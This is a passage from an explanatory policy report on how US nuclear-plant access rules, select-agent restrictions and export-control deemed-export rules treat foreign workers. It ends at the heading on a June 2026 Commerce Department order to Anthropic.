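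The operator's reviewing official then weighs the results together. If the engineer gets access, colleagues must report any behavior that worries them, and the engineer must report any arrest. The official can suspend access while looking into a report. A worker the operator turns down can ask for an independent review by the company's management, but the rule doesn't provide the hearing before a government judge that some TSA applicants can get.

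### What the checks can see of a life abroad

This is the fullest background investigation of the four programs, but much of it depends on American records. FBI fingerprint files hold mainly arrests and convictions reported by US police and courts. If the engineer arrived two years ago, a clean result covers little more than those two years. The investigation doesn't have to include a search of foreign court records. An operator could ask the engineer for a police certificate from India, but section 73.56 doesn't require this. The engineer would risk the job by lying about an Indian conviction, but the operator might have no way to discover the lie.

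Operators also send the FBI's Threat Screening Center, which manages the terrorist watchlist, the names of people with access to the plant. As at ports, this check can catch a known suspect but reveals little about anyone else.

Foreign employers are easier to reach than foreign courts. For a first-time applicant, the employment check covers the previous three years, so an engineer who arrived recently will have Indian employers on the list, while one who came five years ago may have none. Investigators must make their "best effort" to question each employer, which they can do by phone or email. If an employer refuses or hasn't answered within three business days, investigators must record that and get confirmation from at least one source they haven't already used. The same procedure applies to universities. An applicant who spent the period studying must at least show enrollment and grades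 consistent with having attended.

Credit files rarely transfer between countries, so a newcomer's US file may be almost empty. When an applicant who has lived abroad lacks seven years of US credit history, the operator must document its attempts to get financial information from a relevant body in the other country. This also applies to an American returning from a long foreign posting. The attempts don't have to succeed, and the rule doesn't require a substitute source if they fail, although it does require one when an employer fails to answer.

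Operators document and weigh a missing foreign record, but it doesn't automatically exclude anyone. A stricter rule would shut out people from countries with poor records or uncooperative institutions, regardless of their own conduct. Under the more lenient rule, however, operators know least about the most recent arrivals. Even complete foreign records would be weak evidence that a hostile government hadn't sent a worker, because that government could arrange for an employer to vouch for them.

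Like TSA's port check, the required investigation doesn't cover relatives abroad or contacts with foreign officials, partly because of what the program is for. Nuclear plants have to defend against a "design basis threat", the NRC's official description of the attackers they must be able to stop. The NRC's proposed rule *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) describes that threat as focused on non-state actors. An investigation designed to find a disturbed or criminal insider won't necessarily find one working for a foreign intelligence service.

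### Checking a visa holder's status

Paragraph (d)(3) of section 73.56 has one requirement specifically for foreign nationals. The operator must "validate the claimed non-immigration status that the individual has provided is correct". The NRC uses "non-immigration status" to mean a visa holder's status. Its notices on the paragraph deal only with visa holders, and a green-card holder has no such status to validate.

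The easiest way to comply is through SAVE, the immigration service database that TSA also uses. The NRC's *Personnel Access Authorization Requirements for Non-Immigrant Foreign Nationals* (2026) explains the steps. An operator signs an agreement with the NRC, which has offered free access to SAVE since 2007. The operator then enters the engineer's name, date of birth and an identifying number, such as the one on the I-94 arrival record, and selects "Employment" as the purpose. SAVE usually responds within minutes and may display a photograph for the operator to compare with the one on the engineer's documents.

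For an H-1B engineer, the response should show a nonimmigrant with temporary permission to work, which satisfies paragraph (d)(3). An F-1 graduate with a valid work permit should get the same result, so the robotics graduate who couldn't get a port card could pass the status check at a nuclear plant.

If a SAVE check shows no permission to work, the operator normally shouldn't give the person unescorted access for a job. Some business visitors are an exception, because they can lawfully do certain business in the United States without work authorization. A German technician visiting without a visa might therefore be able to enter a reactor site unescorted once the operator has completed the rest of the investigation, but would need a specially annotated visa to apply for a port card.

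Contractors can't use SAVE, but they can use E-Verify, a federal system that compares an employee's work-eligibility form with government records. The operator has to make sure they use it.

### The dispute over work eligibility

The requirement goes back to a 2002 case in which a foreign national used a fraudulent Social Security number and alien registration card to get unescorted access to a plant. According to the NRC's *Draft Regulatory Issue Summary on Personnel Access Authorization Requirements* (2023), a presentation to the industry, the commission issued a notice called "Confirmation of Employment Eligibility" in August 2002. In January 2003 it ordered plants to tighten their vetting, including by verifying employment. It rescinded the order in 2011 because it considered all of the order's requirements to be part of the 2009 version of section 73.56.

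In October 2017, investigators from the Department of Homeland Security asked the NRC to look into how a foreign national had gained access to a plant. The NRC's *Clarification of Personnel Access Authorization Requirements for Non-Immigrant Foreign Nationals* (2020), a draft notice, reports that a plant employee and the foreign national had both deliberately submitted inaccurate information. The NRC then reviewed five years of access given to foreign nationals and investigated two more cases. In one, a contract worker had given false information on a personal history questionnaire and lacked the proper visa for the work. In the other, someone whose visa didn't permit work had deliberately withheld information from the operator.

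The numbers were small for a five-year review of the whole industry, and the NRC didn't report that any of the three had tried to damage a plant. But all three cases involved deliberate deception, which matters because the program depends on people telling the truth about themselves.

Operators had been checking status in different ways. Some relied on a specialist to examine the passport, visa and other documents. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2022), operators generally did not investigate the work eligibility of people they didn't employ, such as contractors' staff. Immigration law makes that the employer's job.

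The NRC argued that checking identity had to include checking work eligibility. It reasoned that a visa holder's status is the purpose for which the government admitted that person. The visa category records that purpose and determines what work the person can do. An operator that only looked at a visa could not confirm that the category covered the job. The 2020 draft gave the example of a B-2 tourist visa, which doesn't permit employment. The commission also pointed out that its 2006 proposal for the rule had defined validation as consulting reliable sources other than the applicant.

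The industry had several objections:

- **Identity and eligibility are different questions.** The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, said the 2020 draft "inappropriately conflates" access rules with the immigration rules that employers must follow.
- **This was a new requirement.** Morgan Lewis' *Industry Responds to NRC’s Draft Guidance on True Identity Verification Requirements* (2020) quotes comments that the draft "would substantially expand the existing requirement". Some commenters on the 2022 draft said it would amount to a "backfit", a new demand on existing plants that the NRC normally has to justify.
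- **SAVE couldn't do what the NRC wanted.** Commenters said the 2022 draft misunderstood the system's capabilities.

The first objection is logically sound. An operator can know exactly who an engineer is and have good reason to trust them even if the contractor has made a mistake with the visa. The claim that the requirement was new is less convincing, because the institute told operators in its own 2009 guidance that they "should confirm eligibility for employment" through the immigration service. In November 2017, the institute also sent operators a bulletin reminding them to verify foreign workers' status. But advising operators to confirm that someone may work at all is a smaller demand than requiring them to match each visa category to a particular job.

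### From the 2022 notice to the 2026 notice

On May 27, 2022, the NRC mistakenly published Regulatory Issue Summary 2022-02, which looked like its final position. The following month, it published a draft for comment in *Personnel Access Authorization Requirements for Non-Immigrant Foreign Nationals* (2022). The notice never took effect under its original number, which the NRC's *Regulatory Issue Summaries* page for 2022 lists for an unrelated notice on leaks during reactor operation.

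More drafts followed in December 2022 and April 2025. In July 2025, officials held a closed meeting with operators that wanted to use methods other than government databases. The commission conceded the main points that September. In the NRC's *Response to Nuclear Energy Institute Letter Providing Comments*, a senior official called the institute's approach reasonable and agreed to revise the notice. The final version, Regulatory Issue Summary 2026-01, is dated February 2, 2026.

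| Question | NRC position in 2022 | NRC position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What must the operator confirm? | That the person is eligible to work at a US nuclear plant | That the person's claimed immigration status is correct |
| Must the visa category fit the type of work? | Yes | No, if SAVE shows temporary permission to work |
| Is examining documents enough? | No, not by itself | Yes, if a qualified expert can tell whether they are authentic |
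| What about business visitors whom SAVE lists as not authorized for employment? | Access for work required proof of eligibility | Some may still qualify for unescorted access |

The NRC's Federal Register announcement, *Regulatory Issue Summary* (2026), attributes the change for business visitors to operator feedback. The final notice also reminds operators that they can bring in a foreign national with an escort in urgent cases.

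The new position on documents is hard to reconcile with the rest of the notice, which still requires information from sources independent of the applicant. An expert who examines the engineer's passport and visa is relying mostly on documents the engineer supplied. The expert may spot a forgery, but a genuine visa can remain in a passport after the job it was issued for has ended. A database search is more likely to catch that. SAVE has limits too. Permission to work for one company doesn't extend to another, and the notice doesn't require operators to look beyond the basic result, so an engineer who had changed contractors without a new H-1B petition might pass.

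The NRC currently isn't penalizing operators for certain violations of paragraph (d)(3). It adopted this policy in February 2020 because its inspectors had no clear criteria for judging the checks. Pham, the acting head of enforcement, extended it to June 30, 2027, in *Enforcement Discretion Not to Cite Certain Violations of 10 CFR 73.56 Requirements* (2026). The extension still allows action against individuals, so a worker who lied about a visa could face consequences even if the operator that missed the lie does not.

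### The June 2026 proposal and newer reactors

In June 2026, the NRC proposed deleting the sentence on foreign nationals from paragraph (d)(3). Operators would still have to verify everyone's true identity, but the rule would no longer specify how. The proposal is part of a wider revision under a May 2025 executive order to reduce unnecessary burdens on the nuclear industry.

The status check would move to guidance, which isn't binding. A draft of that guidance, the NRC's *Access Authorization Program for Nuclear Power Plants* (2026), says operators "should" validate a foreign national's status and offers the same choice between a federal database and an expert's examination of documents. Operators could use another method if they could justify it. Most would probably keep their current checks, but an inspector would find it harder to cite an operator that didn't.

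Two less conspicuous changes would also affect foreign staff. The first is that operators would no longer have to recheck workers' credit periodically. The NRC considers these rechecks of little value because criminal record updates and observation by colleagues are better at revealing problems. That may be true for workers who already had a long US credit history at the first check, but the Indian engineer's file was nearly empty then, so a recheck would be the first to show several years of financial behavior.

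The proposal would give operators of new plants until they first load fuel into the reactor to have the full vetting program in place. They now need it before nuclear fuel arrives in the protected area. The NRC reasons that unused fuel is no more dangerous on site than it was in transit. Until loading began, construction workers, including foreign specialists, would face only the plant's own pre-employment screening and access controls.

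The NRC's *Extension of Comment Period on Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) moved the deadline for public comments past July 27. The proposal was apparently still pending in late October, when gHale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (2026) described a different rule as the first major change to reactor regulations finalized under the executive order.

Some newer reactors can use a lighter program under section 73.120. The NRC created it for advanced plants licensed under the part 53 rules, which it finalized in March 2026. To qualify, a plant must show that attackers could not cause a dangerous release by disabling any combination of its equipment, even if no guard or operator intervened. The proposal would let plants licensed under the older rules qualify too.

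A plant in this program doesn't have to give psychological assessments or formally train staff to observe one another. It can instead tell them how to report questionable behavior. The relief is based on how little harm an insider could do, and the NRC applies it to citizens and foreign nationals alike. But for a recent immigrant, it removes two of the checks that don't depend on foreign records, so the operator would rely more on the checks that are least able to cover time spent abroad.

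### Clearances and nuclear technology

The engineer would also need a "Q" or "L" clearance under part 25 of the NRC's rules to see classified information, and getting one normally means becoming a US citizen first. Most plant jobs don't involve classified information. Details of a plant's defenses are usually "safeguards information", which is sensitive but unclassified. Seeing it requires a fingerprint check under section 73.57 but not a clearance.

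Nuclear technology is subject to a separate export rule, part 810 of title 10. The Department of Energy administers the rule and also restricts Chinese citizens' access to its own laboratories. Part 810 covers unclassified knowledge of how to design, build and run reactors, among other things. Sharing that knowledge with a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, as under export law generally. Green-card holders, refugees and asylees are exempt.

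For visa holders, access to reactor technology depends on nationality. The department's 2015 revision of part 810 listed countries whose citizens could receive most of it without individual permission. China, Russia and India were not on the list. A US reactor design firm that hired the Indian engineer would therefore normally need the Secretary of Energy's specific authorization before sharing controlled designs.

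The 2015 rule has an exception for workers at NRC-licensed plants and other facilities. An employer can share most controlled technology with a citizen of an unlisted country who has unescorted access under the NRC's rules. The person must be lawfully employed by a US employer and sign a confidentiality agreement, and the employer must report the arrangement to the department. The exception doesn't cover the most sensitive technology, such as uranium enrichment.

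The same Indian engineer could receive reactor technology at a power plant without the individual authorization that the design firm would need. In effect, the Department of Energy accepts the plant operator's judgment of the person in place of its own review of an export to India. But the operator's investigation is mainly meant to prevent sabotage, while part 810 is meant to stop nuclear technology from spreading. An engineer who poses no sabotage risk could still pass on what they learned at the plant.

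## Select agents: a bar on nationals of designated countries

An Iranian citizen on an H-1B visa can qualify for a port card, an airport badge or unescorted access to a nuclear plant, but would commit a federal crime by knowingly possessing anthrax bacteria in a laboratory. Congress wrote this nationality bar into the USA PATRIOT Act in October 2001, during the anthrax letter attacks that killed five people.

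### Who counts as a restricted person

Section 175b of the U.S. Code's *Title 18* forbids a "restricted person" to possess, ship or receive a select agent. The definition covers:

- people convicted of a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, or under indictment for one
- fugitives from justice
- unlawful users of controlled drugs
- people with certain official findings of mental illness, or a past commitment to a mental institution
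- people with a dishonorable discharge from the US armed forces
- non-citizens who are in the country unlawfully
- non-citizens without a green card who are nationals of a state sponsor of terrorism
- anyone who acts for the government of such a country or under its control
- members of certain terrorist organizations and people who act for them

Most of these categories also appear in the federal law on who may own a gun, but the bar on nationals of particular countries does not.

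The nationality clause depends on citizenship, not birthplace. It does not cover someone born in Tehran whose only citizenship is now Canadian. But it makes no exception for dual citizens, so a citizen of both Iran and Canada on a US work visa appears to be a restricted person.

In 2004, Congress added the clause on people who act for a listed government. It partly closes the gap left by the green-card exemption, because it applies to green-card holders and even US citizens. But it is harder to enforce than the nationality clause, because the FBI needs evidence of a link to the government rather than just someone's citizenship and immigration status.

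Section 262a of title 42 of the U.S. Code also lets the government limit or deny a person's access if a federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects them of a terrorism crime, of knowing involvement with a terrorist or violent organization, or of being an agent of a foreign power. The foreign power can be any country, so this last ground is the main one for excluding a scientist who secretly works for China or Russia.

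The term "agent of a foreign power" comes from surveillance law, which defines it more broadly for visa holders than for citizens and green-card holders. A visa holder can meet the definition just by acting in the United States as a foreign government's employee, which might describe a visiting scientist on leave from a state institute. A citizen or green-card holder generally meets it only by knowingly taking part in something like espionage or terrorism.

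| Ground | Who it can apply to | Which countries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| National of a state sponsor of terrorism | Non-citizens without a green card | Listed countries | Automatic refusal |
| Acting for a state sponsor's government | Anyone | Listed countries | Automatic refusal |
| Suspected agent of a foreign power | Anyone, with a broader definition for visa holders | Any country | Officials decide case by case |

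### The countries on the list

The United States removed Syria from its list of state sponsors of terrorism in August 2026, leaving only Iran, Cuba and North Korea, according to NOTUS's *U.S. Removes Syria From State Sponsor of Terrorism List*. China and Russia are not on the list, so a Chinese or Russian virologist on a work visa can seek access to Ebola virus on the same terms as a Canadian one. The same rule at an AI lab would not exclude Chinese researchers.

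Decisions about the list are made for foreign policy reasons that have little to do with laboratories. The Congressional Research Service's *Syria's State Sponsor of Terrorism Designation* (2026) explains how Syria came off the list after more than 46 years. A removal can take effect 45 days after the president certifies to Congress that a government has not supported international terrorism for six months and has promised not to do so in future. In Syria's case, Secretary of State Marco Rubio cited the new government's commitments and the country's economic recovery.

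Syria's removal from the list of state sponsors of terrorism took effect on a Monday, according to the Washington Examiner's *US removes Syria's state sponsor of terrorism designation*. A Syrian microbiologist on an H-1B was a restricted person the weekend before and was no longer one by the end of Monday, although the scientist's record, training and contacts had not changed. The microbiologist would still have to pass the FBI's assessment before working with a select agent.

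Cuba's status also changed briefly, at least on paper. The Week's *Why Cuba and 3 other countries are on the State Sponsors of Terrorism list* reports that the Biden administration removed Cuba from the list and President Trump put it back a week later, on January 20, 2025. The removal probably never made Cuban scientists eligible, because the 45-day notice period had not ended. The Center Square still dates Cuba's current designation to 2021.

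A scientist can also lose eligibility when their country returns to the list. Besides Syria, the United States has removed Iraq, South Yemen, Libya, North Korea, Cuba and Sudan. It relisted North Korea in 2017 and Cuba in 2021. A Cuban national on a US visa who was legally working with a select agent would have become a restricted person on the day of the 2021 decision.

Section 175b still cites a 1979 export law that Congress repealed in 2018. The repeal probably makes no practical difference, because a newer law kept the old designations in force and section 175b also cites two other statutes that remain valid.

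### The FBI's security risk assessment

Suppose the Indian engineer from the earlier examples takes a job maintaining freezers and ventilation at a university laboratory that stores plague bacteria. India is not a designated country, so the engineer can apply for access.

The university first has to decide that the engineer has a legitimate need for access. Under the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, people have access if they could get hold of an agent, even if their job never requires them to touch it. The university could avoid the assessment by having an approved colleague escort the engineer at all times, or by moving the bacteria elsewhere during repairs.

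If the university wants the engineer to work alone near the freezers, the process is as follows:

1. **Request:** the university's responsible official, who manages its compliance with the select agent rules, enters the engineer in the program's electronic system and obtains a personal identification number.
2. **Form and fingerprints:** the engineer fills in form FD-961, which the official checks and signs. The form goes to the FBI's Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group with two fingerprint cards.
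3. **Database search:** the FBI searches criminal, immigration, national security and other federal databases. By law, it can do so only to find out whether the engineer is a restricted person or falls under one of the suspicion grounds.
4. **Decision:** the FBI reports its findings to the select agent program, which grants or denies access and informs the university. If it denies access, it must also tell the engineer.

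A foreign applicant must already be in the United States with a valid visa, so a laboratory cannot get a recruit approved before the person moves. It can rule out an Iranian visa holder in advance, but it may not learn about other problems until the recruit has arrived.

The assessment is only an electronic records check. Unlike a nuclear plant operator, the FBI does not have to interview former employers or references, or examine the applicant's credit and psychological health. Like the other programs' checks, the assessment can reveal little about people who recently arrived in the United States.

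The FBI cut an early backlog of 3,855 applications in November 2003 to 401 by June 2004, and then routinely finished applications within 45 days. A laboratory can ask for a faster decision if it has a good reason, such as a disease outbreak or a short visit by a prominent researcher.

Approval lasts up to three years, although the statute allows five. Renewal requires a new form but usually no new fingerprints. The program can cancel approval at any time if it receives relevant new information.

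The engineer can use one assessment to work at several laboratories. But if the university ends the engineer's access before another laboratory has added them to its registration, the engineer must be fingerprinted and assessed again.

An applicant who is refused has 180 days to appeal in writing, must give a factual basis, and remains restricted during the appeal. Officials can rely on secret evidence without showing it to the applicant, and so can a federal court if the case goes further. If the judge decides the applicant should be able to respond to some of that evidence, the government can remove sensitive details from it or summarize it.

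An appeal can correct a mistake about someone's nationality or immigration status, but it does not help an Iranian visa holder if the FBI has both right. Neither select agent statute creates a waiver for nationality, so that person has to wait for a green card or for Iran to come off the list.

In the meantime, the researcher can still do related work. Restricted persons may use the weakened strains that the program excludes from its rules. They may also enter a room where a laboratory keeps select agents if the laboratory has secured the material and an approved escort watches them continuously.

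### Suitability checks for the most dangerous agents

Tier 1 is the government's category for the agents with the greatest potential for deliberate misuse and mass casualties. These agents include the Ebola, Marburg and smallpox viruses and the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague. In 2024, 230 laboratories and other entities were registered, 119 of them for at least one Tier 1 agent, according to the Federal Select Agent Program.

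The plague laboratory therefore has to make its own judgment about the engineer. Since 2013, federal regulations have required laboratories with Tier 1 agents to assess whether people are suitable before giving them access, and to keep monitoring them afterward. Laboratories must also enable staff to report their own problems and their colleagues' worrying behavior, and train them to do so.

These checks resemble those in the nuclear program, but the regulations for them are much less specific. They do not prescribe a psychological test or a number of years of job history, and they do not mention nationality. Each laboratory writes its own procedures. A laboratory can turn down someone the FBI has cleared, but it cannot use a favorable suitability assessment to admit a restricted person.

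An American suspect prompted the additional checks. In 2008, the FBI identified Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an Army laboratory, as the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters, but he died before prosecutors could bring charges. As a US citizen, he would have passed any nationality test, and a search for foreign ties would have been misdirected.

Two expert bodies reviewed the screening of laboratory staff in 2009. One of them, the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, recommended keeping the FBI assessment but widening the appeal so that officials could consider the circumstances behind a disqualifying fact. If the wider appeal had covered nationality, a refugee from Iran could have argued that their history made them a low risk. Congress would probably have had to change the law first, because the bar leaves officials no discretion.

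The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advised against creating a national personnel reliability program like the military's, because there was too little evidence that such programs prevent insider attacks to justify the burden on research. The Tier 1 rules were a compromise that required laboratories to monitor their staff but let each laboratory decide how.

### How many people the program refuses

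At the end of 2024, 8,902 people had approval to work with select agents. The program granted 4,210 approvals that year and refused 18 people as restricted persons, none of them because of nationality. These figures come from a September 2025 report, which was still the newest in July 2026, according to the CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports*.

The approvals below include renewals.

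| Year | Approvals granted | People refused | Criminal conviction | Unlawful presence | National of a listed country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 3,835 | 27 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| 2020 | 2,577 | 12 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 2021 | 4,057 | 22 | 11 | 4 | 1 |
| 2022 | 3,861 | 16 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| 2023 | 2,796 | 17 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 4,210 | 18 | 6 | 7 | 0 |

The remaining refusals were mostly for drug use, findings of mental illness or pending charges. The Federal Select Agent Program attributed one refusal in 2023 to both a conviction and mental illness, and the table counts it as a conviction. The program gave reasons for only 11 of the 12 refusals in 2020.

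Over the six years, the program refused 112 people, or about one for every 190 approvals. Only two of the refusals were for nationality, but the bar probably affected more people than that. A laboratory knows a candidate's citizenship before it submits a name, and has no reason to pay for fingerprints and wait weeks for a certain refusal. Some Iranian students probably also avoid the field because they know they could not do the work. The annual reports divide approvals by type of institution but not by citizenship, so they do not show how many non-citizens work with select agents.

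Refusals for unlawful presence rose from one in 2020 to seven in 2024, when they became the most common kind. As with the airport audit, some of these cases may reflect outdated records. The Federal Select Agent Program reversed two such refusals from 2019, and another in 2021, after the applicants showed they were in the country lawfully. These three applicants were among the seven people who won appeals between 2019 and 2024. The program reported two other successful appeals for 2022 without explaining them.

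### What the rules did to research

Scientists worried early on that the new laws would drive people away from work the country needed. *Pathogen Security*, a review of the rules and their effects, cites the microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman, who argued that the restrictions might hinder research on countermeasures and leave society more vulnerable to biological threats.

In 2010, Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and two colleagues tested this concern in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They analyzed research on anthrax bacteria and Ebola virus published before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002. For comparison, they also analyzed research on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent. They counted papers, authors and newcomers to each field, and mapped which institutions published together.

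By most of these measures, the fields grew. More organizations took part in anthrax and Ebola research after 2002, and they collaborated more. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, no small group of institutions became gatekeepers for everyone else. However, authors entered and left select agent research at a higher rate than before, with no such increase in the *Klebsiella* literature.

The largest change was in cost. Scientists published an average of 17 anthrax papers per $1 million of funding before 2002 and three afterward, according to The Scientist's *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. The study estimated that the cost per paper rose two- to fivefold for select agent research as a whole.

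The study cannot show how much of this increase came from the security rules. Federal funding for biodefense surged after the anthrax letters, and a surge can lower the number of papers per dollar even without new regulation, because new laboratories take years to build and money for vaccines may produce few publications. *Klebsiella* research had no comparable boom, so comparing the fields cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the laws.

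Laboratories also had to register, install locks, keep inventories and prepare for inspections at the same time as the government began screening staff. The nationality bar directly excludes only a small number of people, so it probably accounts for little of the fivefold increase in costs.

The findings on foreign scientists are mixed. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism Preparedness Act have measurable impacts on scientific research* says the laws restricted international collaboration. Yet joint papers between US and foreign scientists became more common for Ebola. They declined for the part of anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. The nationality bar does not obviously explain that decline, because the work did not require access to the dangerous form of the agent.

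Coauthorship is also a poor measure of the bar's effects. A French coauthor usually works in a French laboratory, where section 175b does not apply. An Iranian doctoral student at an American university would count as a US author. If the bar led that student to switch to cancer research, the data would show only that someone had left the field or never entered it. A study of the nationality clause would need to follow graduate students and postdoctoral researchers by citizenship and visa status, before and after their countries were added to or removed from the list.

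### The green-card exemption

The best argument for exempting green-card holders is that they have settled in the United States. They can stay indefinitely, and many have lived there long enough for the FBI to have a meaningful record to search. The exemption also lets laboratories keep experienced scientists who are not yet citizens.

A bar without the exemption would be harder to defend in court. Judge Takasugi applied strict scrutiny to the airport screener law even though screeners were federal employees, and most people who work with select agents are not.

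The exemption's weakness is that a green card does not prove long residence in the country. A person who marries a US citizen abroad can arrive with permanent residence and become eligible almost immediately. Someone from the same country who has spent eight years in American laboratories on student and work visas remains excluded, even though the FBI has far more information about that person. Both may have relatives in their home country whom its government could threaten.

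This could be a security reason to remove the exemption, but doing so would newly bar only people whom no agency has reason to suspect. The law already bars green-card holders who work for a listed government, and it lets officials exclude suspected agents of any other country. Laboratories reported no thefts of select agents in 2021, 2023 or 2024, so the reports from those years give no sign that exempt green-card holders were stealing them. The absence of thefts doesn't show that the nationality bar works either, since locks, inventories and the rest of the screening could explain it.

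Universities have had the opposite complaint. Jamie Lewis Keith objected that some of the laws passed after September 11 replaced educational institutions' judgment with law enforcement's. The nationality bar goes further by leaving no room for law enforcement's judgment either.

The Department of Energy uses the same list of countries more flexibly. At Berkeley Lab, one of its research laboratories, a senior department official must approve entry for anyone who is a citizen of a listed country, was born in one, or has an employer or sponsor there. This rule covers more people than section 175b because it includes birthplace and affiliation, but the official can let them in.

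Congress could do something similar for select agents by making nationality a reason for closer review instead of automatic refusal. The FBI's database search would be too limited for this, because the review would have to cover the applicant's work, contacts and finances, including those abroad. Each investigation would be slow and expensive. That would probably be affordable if few people from the listed countries applied, but much less so if the list grew to include a country that supplies as many scientists as China.

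## Export controls on foreign staff, and the June 2026 order to Anthropic

AI labs have no federal vetting program of their own, but export-control law already limits what they can share with some of their foreign employees. A company can break this law without sending anything abroad. If an engineer in Texas explains a controlled chip-making process to an Indian colleague on a work visa, the law treats the conversation as an export to India. In June 2026, the Commerce Department relied on the same principle when it ordered Anthropic to keep foreigners, including its own foreign employees, from accessing two AI models.

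### What counts as a deemed export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which mainly cover civilian technology that could also have military uses. BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines a deemed export as the release of "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Part 810, the separate rule on reactor technology, works similarly.

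"Technology" means information needed to develop, produce or use a product. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a company releases it by letting a foreign person inspect something that reveals it, or by passing it on in speech or writing. A visitor who glances at a machine hasn't necessarily learned how to build one. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not always a release, and neither is the mere possibility of access, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

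The rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, which computers run. A visa holder can therefore run a program at work even if they would need a license to read its source code.

Many deemed exports don't need a license. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs* explain that a company needs one only if it would need a license to send the same technology to the foreign employee's home country. The BIS regulations also exclude published information and the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. An AI lab's secret training methods don't qualify for either exclusion, but the lab can share them with foreign staff without a license unless the methods are on the government's control list or BIS imposes a special requirement.

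The EAR does not regulate hiring. A company can employ anyone who has permission to work, as long as it keeps them away from technology they aren't licensed to receive. Current ties to a foreign employer can matter more than past ones. BIS gives the example of an Indian citizen who used to work for an organization on the Entity List, a list of foreign organizations that face extra restrictions. The new employer can treat them like any other Indian citizen. But if they are only on sabbatical from the listed organization, BIS treats releasing technology to them as releasing it to that organization, and the company needs a license even for technology it could normally send to India.

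### Who is a foreign person

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, defines a foreign person as anyone who is not a US citizen, a green-card holder or a "protected individual", such as a refugee or asylee. The definition therefore includes people on H-1B, O-1, L-1 and F-1 visas.

The green-card exemption is consistent with BIS's rule that a release of technology counts as an export to the country where the recipient most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. For most green-card holders that country is the United States, so BIS doesn't treat the release as an export to another country.

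Refugees and asylees are exempt because Congress borrowed the term "protected individual" from the immigration law against job discrimination, so employers do not have to restrict workers whom that law protects. The exemption also makes export law less strict than the select agent program. An employer needs no license to share controlled technology with an Iranian asylee who lacks a green card, but that asylee cannot work with anthrax bacteria.

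The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and the technical data behind them, exempt the same groups (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024). They treat multiple nationalities more strictly. Under *22 C.F.R. § 120.50*, releasing technical data to a foreign person counts as an export to every country where that person is a permanent resident or has ever been a citizen.

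The table compares these rules with the select agent bar. Everyone in it except the green-card holder is in the United States on a work visa.

| Person | Select agent bar | EAR: export to | ITAR: export to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian citizen who later also became Canadian | Apparently barred | Canada | Iran and Canada |
| Former Iranian citizen who is now only Canadian | Not barred | Canada | Iran and Canada |
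| Indian citizen with permanent residence in Britain | Not barred | Britain | India and Britain |
| Iranian citizen with a US green card | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

The EAR approach is simple to apply, but someone can change their classification by acquiring a second passport. When someone's status is uncertain, for example because of possible links to a foreign weapons program, BIS can look at their family, professional and financial ties to decide which country counts.

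### "Substantive contacts" under the arms-export rules

One part of ITAR is based on more than nationality. When a foreign company, such as a British manufacturer, has US approval to receive American defense technology, the eCFR's *§ 126.18 Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees* gives it two ways to share that technology with employees from other countries without asking the State Department about each person.

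The simpler way covers employees whose only nationalities are from NATO or European Union members, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland. If local law prevents the company from using that method, it can rely on security clearances from its own government or screen its employees for "substantive contacts" with countries that ITAR restricts. These contacts include:

- regular travel to the country
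- recent or continuing contact with its agents, brokers or nationals
- business relationships, a home or a salary there
- continued allegiance to it
- other conduct that suggests the person might divert the technology

Under the rule, nationality alone does not prohibit access. But if an employee has substantive contacts with people from the most restricted countries, including China, the company must presume a risk of diversion unless the State Department decides otherwise. The presumption could cover many immigrants who have done nothing suspicious, since someone who grew up in China will probably still talk to people there.

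Akin Gump's *New ITAR Exemption for Dual and Third Country National Employees* (2011) explains that the State Department introduced the exemption partly because the older rules conflicted with privacy and labor laws abroad. Those rules had effectively forced foreign companies to collect their workers' nationalities and countries of birth.

A US AI lab could copy this screening, but section 126.18 would not exempt it from needing approval to share arms data with its own visa-holding staff. Approval for Chinese nationals is very unlikely because ITAR's policy is to deny such licenses. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* points out that a lab can't always predict whether a model's answer will contain controlled weapons data. The lab might therefore need to keep Chinese staff without green cards out of certain tests, such as those designed to elicit instructions for chemical or biological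 weapons. That would be a much narrower restriction than barring them from the model.

### Licenses and technology control plans

Suppose the Indian engineer from the earlier examples joins a company that designs advanced chips, and the job involves technology that requires a license for India. The company applies to BIS through an online system. According to Mondaq's *BIS issues new guidelines for preparing export license applications involving foreign persons*, it must submit:

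- copies of the engineer's passport, visa and work authorization
- a letter of explanation
- the engineer's resume
- a technology control plan

The company must also describe in detail how the technology will be used and give its number on the control list. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications alongside BIS. The resume helps officials judge whether the engineer might pass the technology to someone unauthorized. BIS generally approves these applications unless it considers that risk unacceptable, according to Locke Lord (2024).

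Unlike the select agent bar, export licensing lets officials approve an engineer based on the engineer's own circumstances, although nationality determines whether a license is needed. Each application covers one person, and the engineer has to stay off the controlled work while waiting. A resume is also weak evidence of loyalty, because it shows where someone studied and worked but not whether a foreign government is threatening their family.

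BIS looks for six elements in a technology control plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. In a conventional company, the security measures might include locked rooms and a record of who opened which files. But an AI model can generate controlled information that was never in a file, so Just Security recommends that labs record employees' prompts and the models' outputs.

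### The order of June 12

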